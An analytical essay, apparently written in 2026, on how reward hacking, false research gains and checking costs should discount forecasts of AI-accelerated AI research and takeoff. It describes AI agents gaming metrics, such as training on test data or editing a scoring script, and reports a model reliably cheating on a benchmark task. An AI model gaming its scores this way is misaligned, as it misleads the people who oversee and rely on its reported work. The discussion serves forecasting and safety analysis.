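# Metric gaming and checking costs as a discount on forecasts of AI research speedup

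## What a research speedup forecast counts, and where false progress can enter

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to do the research behind the next ones. Many forecasts of fast AI progress depend on this practice. If AI speeds up AI research, better systems arrive sooner and speed it up further, and years of ordinary progress might fit into months. But some of the speedup may be false. An AI system can raise the score that a company uses to judge its work without doing better work, and an improvement that looked real in one experiment can vanish in the next. People also have to spend time checking which results they can trust. These are reasons to discount the forecasts somewhat, by an amount that depends on what a forecast counts as progress and where the losses enter the calculation.

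### The loop and the multiplier

AI models become more capable when companies train them with more computing power ("compute") or find better algorithms and data for using it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

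Once AI models help to find such improvements, they create a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models find further algorithms. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham, notes that some writers apply the term to any feedback at all, while others reserve it for fully autonomous growth. It is more useful to ask how strong the feedback is.

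Forecasters often express the speedup at a given moment as a research progress multiplier: how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it, at fixed compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define it in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, by comparing two imaginary projects. In one, the leading AI company uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research as it normally would. In the other, it may use AI for that research only in fixed roles, such as generating training data or serving as the subject of an experiment. Neither project may add much compute. The multiplier is the number of weeks of work without AI that would produce the same progress as one week with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a multiplier of 5 for an AI that can do all the coding in AI research.

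The multiplier is much smaller than coding uplift, which is how many times more coding a person gets done per hour with AI, because researchers also wait for experiments to run, argue about what the results mean and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would be about 100 times faster when research as a whole is 5 times faster. A forecaster can therefore infer little about the multiplier from a large coding uplift, even when all the code is good. Researcher uplift is a separate quantity that measures how many times more research value a person produces with AI at fixed compute.

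Nobody has run the without-AI project, so Kokotajlo and Lifland base their multipliers on reasoning about the research process and on small surveys of AI researchers. They say that much of this is guesswork. False progress can't enter through the definition of the multiplier, because an improvement that doesn't exist adds nothing to either side of the comparison. An estimate of the multiplier needs a discount only if the people who made it mistook false progress for real progress.

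### How an improvement can be false

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data it did not see in training. The agent might find a better training method, which is what the company wants. It might also train the model on the test data, or edit the scoring script to print a lower number. Both of these shortcuts are reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting the way it is scored instead of doing the task as intended.

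The agent can also report a false gain without exploiting anything. A false gain is a research improvement that vanishes or shrinks on an independent rerun, on new data or at larger scale, whatever its cause. Suppose the agent tries 100 changes to the training method, none of which has any effect, and random variation between training runs moves the test loss by about 0.01 (one standard deviation). The best of the 100 runs will still look about 0.025 better than average. With 1,000 useless changes, the best run will look about 0.032 better. An agent that honestly reports the best run as an improvement has reported a false gain. Faster research makes this worse if standards of proof stay the same, because the more changes an agent tries, the better its best run will look by chance.

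The example is close to real practice, since the 700-fold figure above is based on a loss of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller accounting would also include what the models can do.

Both failures fall under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop measuring what people chose it for once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart first observed this in monetary policy in 1975, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the popular wording to Strathern in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

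The lucky winner is a case of regressional Goodhart. The metric equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the option with the highest score also favors high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes a system outside the range in which anyone observed the link between metric and goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows. Similarly, test loss may track usefulness across ordinary models but not for a model that an agent has spent months tuning solely to lower test loss.

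In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the system in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by changing the records, without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An agent that edits the scoring script to earn its reward is an adversarial case. If the company's own staff edited the script, Manheim and Garrabrant would classify the same act as causal.

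These differences matter when correcting a forecast with a single number. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, since one can estimate the noise and correct for it statistically, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, since behavior changes sharply as a system scales up. Adversarial effects also depend on capability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured the effects of optimizing too hard against a learned score, expected no adversarial effects in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate the score on purpose. It warned that its curves might break down for models strong enough to do so, and a forecast of research speedup is mostly about models stronger than any yet measured.

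### Three places where the losses enter

The simplest possibility is that people overstate the speedup by a constant share. Call the reported multiplier M, and let d be the share of its excess over 1 that is real. Then:

real multiplier = 1 + d(M − 1)

With M = 5 and d = 0.5, the real multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so a year of research with AI produces as much as three years without it, instead of five. The formula discounts only the part of the multiplier above 1, because a multiplier of 1 means that AI contributes nothing. If AI slowed research down overall, for example because people spent months building on false gains, d would have to be negative.

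A constant d can be reasonable in the test-loss example. If the real effects of the agent's changes and the noise in measuring them both follow bell curves centered on zero and of equal width, then on average half of the best-scoring change's apparent gain is real, however many changes the agent tries. This result depends on the bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same setup, in which the metric equals the goal plus error, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme real effects, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse results, and d shrinks as the search gets more intense. A constant share therefore suits ordinary measurement noise, but it is probably too generous for a system that searches very hard for anything that improves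 the score.

Checking reduces the speedup even if all the results are real. Suppose a project takes people ten days without AI, with nine days for the work and one for checking it. If AI does the work nine times faster and checking takes as long as before, the project takes two days. The overall speedup is then 5 rather than 9, which corresponds to d = 0.5. If AI does the work 90 times faster, the project takes 1.1 days, the speedup is about 9, and d falls to roughly 0.09. However fast the work gets, the overall speedup can't exceed 10, because checking still takes a day. A forecaster who measured the share lost to checking today and applied it to a much faster future system would therefore correct far too little.

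Kokotajlo and Lifland reject hard ceilings of this type in general. They argue that an AI that chooses better experiments gets more out of each one, even if some step in the process never speeds up. That's a fair point about research value, but it helps with checking only if the better experiments don't take longer to check.

The losses can also occur between generations of AI. Suppose each new model looks twice as good at research as the one before, but only half of the increase carries over into building its successor. Each generation then improves by a factor of 1.5 rather than 2, which compounds to 7.6-fold after five generations instead of 32-fold. This can happen even if the scores within each generation are accurate. A model might pass every coding benchmark that its predecessor failed and still be hardly any better at deciding which experiment to run.

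In Cunningham and colleagues' model, such a loss would naturally appear as a weaker link in the loop. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, and the strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Weakening one link therefore weakens the whole loop in proportion. If, as in their model, progress can sustain its own acceleration only above a threshold, that could be enough to prevent it from doing so.

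### Whether the models have a parameter for this

"Goodhart friction" is a convenient label for the apparent research progress lost to reward hacking, false gains and checking. It is not an established quantity, and the two models described so far have no explicit parameter for it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the coding AI's effect by multiplying several speedups together. One factor, between 0.8 and 1, can lower the estimate because copies of a single AI may share blind spots. They count checking as a gain, since AI coders would test experiments for bugs before running them and so waste less compute. Neither their estimate nor Cunningham and colleagues' conditions for acceleration include a term for false gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where verification takes few resources, as in making models more efficient to run, and less where it takes many, as in designing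 new architectures.

Forecasters may already allow for false gains outside their equations. In *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), which presents a successor to the AI 2027 models, Lifland moves his median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for possible data shortages. We can't tell from the adjustment whether any of that year and a half is for false gains. We also can't tell whether the multipliers already include such an allowance. A forecaster who had false gains in mind could have written down a lower number, and anyone who then applied d would subtract the same loss twice.

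### When automation comes, and how fast progress runs afterwards

A discount can apply to two forecasts. One is of when AI will be able to do AI research, or the coding part of it, and the other is of how fast AI will progress from then on. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish R&D automatability, the point at which AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at equal cost, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labor, compute or other outside inputs. The first need not lead to the second if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good did not separate the two in 1965, when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

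The forecasts differ in whether they estimate a date, the pace of progress after it, or both. *Takeoff Forecast* assumes the coding AI arrives in March 2027 and estimates only what comes after. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) mainly estimates the date. The December 2025 model covers both. Its first stage ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, and its later stages cover the pace after that.

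Speedup lost before coding is fully automated can delay that automation, because AI already contributes to the research leading to it. The December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor had, in significant part because it assumed smaller speedups before then. Other assumptions can move the date much further. METR's researcher complains that changing one parameter in that model, which governs whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could shift the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

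Losses after automation do not change the date when AI research is automated, but they reduce the progress that follows. Reed (2026) makes this second kind of argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI research will soon be automated, but claims that an AI improving itself against benchmarks inside a datacenter would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its gains would not carry over to work outside the lab.

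## The forecasters' view: bottlenecks are already in the numbers

The best-known forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), already allow for bottlenecks in research. Reed's objection would defeat a forecast that converted faster coding or higher scores directly into research progress, but these forecasts don't do that. Anyone arguing for a further discount has to identify a loss that these forecasters left out.

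### From 100 times to 5 times

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast of April 2025 has four milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than its company's best coder, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher, and artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

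For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need without AI help and with a fixed supply of computer hardware. They then divided that time by the research progress multiplier, which rises along the way.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Calendar years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
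| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

These figures are medians, and the 4 years leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. On these numbers, 118 years of human work take about a year. The uncertainty is enormous, with an 80% interval for the last step that runs from 2.4 to a million human-only years.

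Kokotajlo and Lifland make most of their allowance for bottlenecks in the step from coding 100 times faster to research 5 times faster. They estimate the research speedup by asking how a company could use near-instant coding to get more out of the same computers. The largest gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from moving compute between teams. Today a team that got all of the company's experiment compute instead of a fifth of it might go only 1.5 times faster, because the machines would sit idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, it might go 5 times faster. Smaller experiments contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, less wasted compute another 1.2 to 2, and more informative experiments 1.1 to 1.5. After the small deduction for shared blind spots, the product is about 5.8, which they lower to 5.

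The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and turned to surveys instead. From informal polls, they guessed that frontier researchers with a tenth of their compute would still progress 40% as fast. Extending that guess, they estimated that researchers who worked 30 times faster on the same computers would make progress about 7 times faster. They raised this to 26 after allowing for more copies, better researchers and less diversity. A separate survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies gave 24 after adjustments, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25.

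But the surveys provide little evidence about reward hacking. The five employees imagined 30 AI-powered copies of each colleague, working 30 times as fast. A copy of a trusted colleague would presumably have the same honesty and judgment, so it wouldn't edit the scoring script. If real AI researchers do edit it, the multiplier of 25 is an estimate for a different workforce.

### What AI 2027 allows for weak feedback

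The forecast makes one explicit allowance for research that is hard to judge. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that getting from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. Their two examples of why it might be are that nobody has a quick test for whether research contributes to its field, as there is for whether code works, and that research may require learning from less data. If the problem is scientific, they expect the step to take roughly 2 to 15 human-only years, with a central guess of 5. They reason that the field has overcome similar barriers in years rather than decades, and that most obstacles big enough to stop a superhuman researcher in 2027 would have stopped the superhuman coder too.

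The model divides the five-year delay by the multiplier. As the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25, five years of human-only work take about six months, and fifteen take a year and a half. The weak point of this allowance is that the simulations use the same multipliers however hard research is to evaluate. Kokotajlo and Lifland list uncertainty about the multipliers among the things they had no time to model. If nobody can tell good research from bad, AI help with research should also be worth less. If the multiplier stayed at 2, the same five years of work would take two and a half.

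Elsewhere the allowances are indirect. The time people spend discussing and analyzing results is part of the reason 100 becomes 5, and some of that time is presumably checking. Kokotajlo and Lifland also warn that this bottleneck might start to limit progress earlier than they expect. The factor for blind spots is much harsher for the superhuman researcher, where it multiplies progress by about 0.25 to 0.95, a range they call a wild guess. This factor is the closest thing in the forecast to a discount for undetected errors, since copies of one AI might all fall for the same false gain or exploit the same flaw in a metric.

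The forecasters reply to critics who point to fixed bottlenecks that better-chosen experiments can make up for a slow step. This reply relies on research taste, which means skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The forecasters asked eight people who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was about 6 times, with about 3 times due to the choice of experiments. This is a reasonable argument that taste matters, but it means the reply depends mostly on the skill that is hardest to score.

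### Cheating and the benchmark gap in the 2025 timelines

The takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when that would happen from benchmark trends, which meant dealing with both cheating and luck.

One of the forecasters' methods starts from RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks with automatic scoring. They dropped two of the tasks. Models could succeed at one by luck, which made it unsuitable for a setup that runs many attempts and keeps the best. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the other, and METR had not found a prompt that stopped it. Removing these tasks was a sensible way to clean the data, but it doesn't account for what happens when a company gives an AI real research tasks with the same flaws, since the company can't drop those.

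Lifland and Jurkovic then added time for the gaps between doing well on RE-Bench and doing the job. One gap is working without outside feedback, when the AI no longer gets tests to pass, only a vague description of what the project should deliver. Lifland's median for closing this gap was 6 months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval from under a month to almost four years. Jurkovic's median was 3 months, and two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave about 18 months in aggregate.

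Their other method extrapolates an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. This method makes a large allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 6 months on real work, but about 10 years on an extended version of METR's tasks. That factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which adds about a year and a half to the forecast at the assumed 4.5 months per doubling. Only part of the factor is a discount for artificial tasks, because it also reflects that the people whose times METR used for comparison were not the best experts working with strong incentives.

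A bug in Lifland and Jurkovic's code gives some idea of how much early speedups matter. Suppose the multiplier is 1.1 today and will be 8.5 for the superhuman coder. They intended a multiplier of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, but the code used 3.06. Correcting the error at that point was like applying a d of 0.42, where d is the share from the previous section. The bug had made their median date about nine months earlier.

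### Coding, then taste, then takeoff

The December 2025 model replaced both 2025 forecasts with one simulation. It still begins with METR's time horizons, but it ties them to effective compute, which combines training compute with how efficiently algorithms use it. The forecasters guess what horizon would be long enough for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The simulation then adds up compute, human labor and AI help until effective compute reaches the level that horizon requires.

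The next stage lasts until an AI matches the best human researchers in taste. How long that takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when experiment compute is scarce, how good the AI's taste already is, and how fast that taste improves. In the last stage, AI does all the research, and the simulation follows its progress toward the limits of intelligence.

With median settings, the superhuman coder arrived about five years later than in the most comparable version of the 2025 model. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before full automation. The old model treated a permanent doubling of research effort as a permanent doubling of the pace of progress, even though improvements get harder to find, and it assumed larger speedups before full automation. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about another year, limits on experiment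 compute for another, and updated parameters for the last. These changes shrank the speedup that a discount for reward hacking or false gains would apply to, but they didn't include such a discount.

Forecasters accounted for the gap between benchmarks and real work in the horizon they required. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. The range is so wide that the required horizon can fit almost any view about benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell how large a discount a given forecast includes.

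The forecast has no separate parameter for cheating. Kokotajlo has published worries about the horizon data, including the uneven skill of the people METR used for comparison and a quirk of curve fitting that can lower a better model's score, but he doesn't list cheating among them. If cheating doubled every measured horizon, the real trend would lag the measured one by one doubling, or a matter of months. If newer models cheated more than older ones, the slope would be wrong, and the error would grow with every year of extrapolation.

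### Whether progress feeds on itself

Once AI does all the research, takeoff speed depends on whether better AI finds improvements faster than they get harder to find. Forethought, a research organization, has published models of this question by Eth and Davidson and by Davidson and Houlden. The central parameter, usually called r, is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

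If AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed, the research effort in any month is proportional to the quality of the software. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long, so progress accelerates. With r = 1, every doubling takes equally long, and with r below 1, each takes longer than the last. Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022, and Kokotajlo and Lifland reported in 2025 that he had lowered it to 1.2. Their own forecast implied an r of about 4, because they assumed that 10 years' worth of research would lead to an automated median researcher and 5 more would lead to a superhuman one. Going from 10 years to 15 is 0.6 of a doubling in total research, and over that step the speed of research rises by a factor of about 5, or 2.3 doublings.

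Friction can enter this model in two ways. If AI researchers waste half their effort on false gains at every stage, this halves the effective workforce and everything takes twice as long, but r stays the same and progress still accelerates. If instead part of each apparent doubling in quality is an illusion, because the new model scores better without being a better researcher, r itself falls. With r = 4, acceleration would stop if three quarters of every doubling were false. With r = 2 it would take half, and with r = 1.2 only a sixth. So how much Goodhart's law matters depends on r, which forecasters disagree about for unrelated reasons.

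Human researchers also chase lucky results and build on work that doesn't hold up. If r is estimated from past research effort and improvements, there is a good argument that it already reflects this waste. Only the extra waste that AI causes, compared with people, would then justify a further discount.

Measurement is a harder problem. Davidson and Houlden mainly look at how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses abilities that the older algorithms could hardly have reached with any amount of compute. Davidson had multiplied r by 2 to allow for such abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the factor should be larger. They may be right, but they admit that these gains are harder to measure. If the correction relies on a benchmark that overstates the new abilities, the estimate of r will be too high.

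The December 2025 model uses research taste instead, and its central result is less dramatic than AI 2027's. If only taste improved, each doubling in research speed would take 20% longer than the last, though doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. In the full model, growing compute and further coding automation can still produce a fast takeoff. Friction would change how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows, and a company that picked its AI models by their scores on easily checked research questions might overestimate that rate.

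### Pricing friction into the trend

Since December 2025, the evidence has mostly pushed the group's dates earlier. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, to mid-2030. The main reason was that coding agents had improved faster than they expected, both on METR's time horizons and in commercial use.

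In August 2026 the AI Futures Project addressed the weakness of time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on coding uplift and one on the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster then used a weighted mixture of the three methods. Revenue is useful because customers pay for work they can use, so a model that merely passes tests should eventually disappoint them. But revenue also grows for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company devoting more of its compute to serving customers.

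The group prefers uplift. In the simple version of this approach, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

The forecasters' best answer on friction follows from this method. Brendan Halstead, one of the August forecasters, thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will be the bottleneck for automated coding. That presumably includes whether people can trust an AI's account of its own work. He argues that the uplift trend should already reflect these problems, because they have held uplift down so far. If a coder spends an hour checking what an AI wrote in a minute, a good measurement of uplift already includes that hour, so subtracting it again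 would be double counting.

He also gives the main reason this might fail, which is that trustworthiness and technical skill may be complements, so more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If skill grows faster, the shortage of trustworthiness matters more each year, and the trend slows even though it included the right discount at the start. The same thing happened with checking in the earlier ten-day project example.

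The uplift numbers are also shaky. Anthropic employees reported a median uplift of 1.25 in one survey and a geometric mean of 4 in another seven months later, and the earlier survey covered heavy users of its coding tool. Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, and he treats the 1.04 from a METR study as something like a lower bound. But he correctly points out that a constant bias wouldn't change the doubling time. Halving the present excess would add only one doubling, about five months. The argument fails if the bias is growing, which is plausible because errors get harder to notice as AI output gets longer and more polished.

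The August update put real progress at roughly 70–90% of the pace forecast in AI 2027, depending on which metrics are counted and how, compared with an earlier estimate of 65%. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected metrics like benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift was only 17% of the prediction. A reply from the AI Futures side noted that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The August update attributes part of the uplift shortfall to a lower estimate of initial uplift. Even so, uplift, the metric closest to research speed, was far behind the others, as one would expect if apparent progress converts poorly into faster research.

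The update also made takeoff somewhat slower by simulating the time needed to train a new model before a company can benefit from a better algorithm. To allow for serial bottlenecks that nobody has thought of, Halstead set a six-month minimum, in a quarter of his simulations, on the period from automated coder to an AI that matches top experts in virtually all cognitive tasks. A slow verification step would be one such bottleneck, although he doesn't mention it.

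### The November 2026 revision

Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The estimate was based on METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that the company's AI progress was running at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Thezvi's own probability for 2027 is somewhat under 50%.

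The 1.7 figure deserves more weight than a survey of coders because it comes from the models the research produced. A useless change to a training method doesn't improve the finished model, and time spent checking has already delayed it, so the measured pace should include both losses.

The forecasters' figure is still uncertain. METR tracked an internal index that combines many benchmark results into one capability score. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Taking 80% of the excess over 1 turns 1.9 into 1.72, which matches the forecasters' figure, but it turns 1.1 into 1.08. The 80% share was explicitly a guess. METR judged that growth in training compute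 didn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. A skeptic would most want to read the analysis of possible bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted that too, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable results. A company can improve quickly at such work without improving as quickly at judging which research is worth doing. The same limitation affects a new evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, because it used tasks with verifiable answers. Its preliminary results, which the forecasters saw before the August update, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves partly because of these results.

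Data on everyday work inside AI companies show slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. He argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because the tasks have to be scored automatically. However, his data come mainly from OpenAI and Google, whereas METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail about how its staff use AI.

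## The skeptics' view: gains on metrics will not compound

Most skeptics of a fast takeoff accept that AI already speeds up AI research but doubt that each speedup will lead to a bigger one. Some point to false progress, and others to real progress getting harder to make. The difference matters when discounting a forecast, because forecasting models usually include rising difficulty already.

### Research with a single target

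In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a runaway loop of self-improvement requires that models can keep building their successors, that each generation improves by more than the last, and that the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

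Part of the friction comes from what AI agents are good at. They can already lower a model's test loss on their own, because it is a single number they can measure after every attempt. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful to customers. In later stages of training, companies reward models for completing particular tasks, which ties the metric more closely to useful skills. Even so, Lambert sees a big leap from improving at some tasks to getting better at designing experiments and building a successor. He thinks the best researchers get many ideas to work together across many metrics at once.

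Lambert roughly estimates that when researchers refine a leading model after its initial training, over 90% of the challenge is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in getting there without making the model worse at other things. An agent that reached 97% of the best score might therefore have overcome less than a tenth of the difficulty. He expects scores on PostTrainBench, a benchmark of this work, to become misleading very quickly. He also recalls that automated searches for better model designs were hyped during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed how he did his job.

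Lambert doesn't estimate the total loss, but he expects it to grow as AI systems become more complex. He also expects AI's research ability to level off because the goal is too broad to optimize. His forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential implies a figure for the loss. Under linear growth, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before, which in Forethought's model requires r = 0.5. To reach that value, a forecaster who starts from r = 1.2 would have to believe that 58% of every apparent doubling is false, or 75% if starting from r = 2.

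However, the forecast also depends on the unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) uses a rule of thumb from the research group Epoch AI that five more points on the index correspond to about a doubling of METR's time horizon. Linear growth on the index would therefore mean exponential growth in time horizons. Lambert doesn't say which of the two he expects to be linear.

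The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues nearly the opposite in a passage that appears in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem in about three years. He says AI has overtaken the best humans within a few years in every field where people can check the answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice, and he thinks AI research is such a field.

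Better agents may also design better tests. An agent that can find a training trick can probably also write a hundred varied evaluations, hide them from the agent it is judging, and rerun the promising experiments. That would remove much of the loss from chasing a single number. But a test that takes an hour on a small model can't show whether a change will survive in a full-size one, and the tests an agent writes may miss the same problems the agent does. The loss Lambert describes will grow only if agents improve faster at passing bad tests than at writing good ones. Neither he nor Patel has measured whether this is happening.

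### Benchmarks against OpenAI's own research tasks

Naam cites evidence closer to actual research work. A chart published by OpenAI shows how often its models completed internal research tasks with and without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. Even on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, the models succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, both over the first seven months of 2026 and in July alone.

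Fully automated research would require an AI to complete many such tasks in sequence. If each 15-minute step succeeded 86% of the time and nobody caught the failures, a four-hour project of 16 steps would succeed only about 9% of the time. An agent that noticed and fixed its own mistakes would do much better, which is one reason checking matters.

Naam compares the 15 minutes with what benchmarks would suggest. Epoch's rule of thumb implies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, should complete 11-hour tasks at the same rate. AI 2027 also implied about 11 hours by July 2026. Four hours is 16 times OpenAI's real-world figure of 15 minutes, and 11 hours is 44 times that figure. Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's staff do different work from METR's test tasks, but he thinks the gap is too big for that difference to explain.

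I think the gap is less damaging to the forecasts than it looks.

Lifland's 2025 forecast already assumed that an AI would need a horizon about 20 times longer on benchmark tasks than on real ones, so a 16-fold gap is roughly what he allowed for. The chart may also understate what the models can do, because an employee might step in to save time or change the plan when the model would have finished anyway. Researchers also probably hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold the success rate down.

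If the gap stays the same size, it delays automation by a fixed amount. A factor of 16 is four doublings, or 18 months at the 4.5 months per doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed. If the gap is widening, as Naam's later figures for June to October suggest, the delay grows every year and the allowance of 20 will be too small.

### A loop 5 to 10 times too weak

Naam also claims that even if AI did all the research, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He estimates the strength of the software loop from current data and compares it with the strength it would need. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), he calls this a tentative calibration and expects to revise it.

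In one of his data points, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher, which is an elasticity of about 0.1. If every other link in the loop had an elasticity of 1, this link alone would leave the loop at a tenth of the strength it needs.

This loss would be constant, but the loop would still fade because each improvement would lead to a smaller one. If we read Naam's loop strength as Forethought's r, his range is 0.1 to 0.2. Even at 0.2, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the one before, so nearly all further progress would have to come from more compute and other outside inputs.

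But the OpenAI figures only weakly support such a low number. They count experiments rather than what researchers learned from them, and the supply of computers limits how many experiments anyone can run. People also still decided much of what to try. If AI took over those decisions, extra tokens might produce more progress than they do now. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by contrast, concludes from evidence on past software progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research.

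Newer evidence has also weakened one of Naam's supporting points. In September he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, but in November METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that skeptics of that estimate, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, have complained about a lack of rigor or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out about two weeks before the company's planned stock market listing.

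Even if METR is right, a faster pace doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. AI could make research 1.7 times as fast as before and then speed it up no further. Refuting Naam would require a multiplier that keeps rising as models improve, without needing ever more compute.

Most of the weakness Naam describes comes from improvements getting harder to find, not from Goodhart friction. Those improvements are still real, and r already accounts for the difficulty of finding them. Only the part of the gap that comes from overstated gains would justify a further discount.

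### Thousands of agents on one problem

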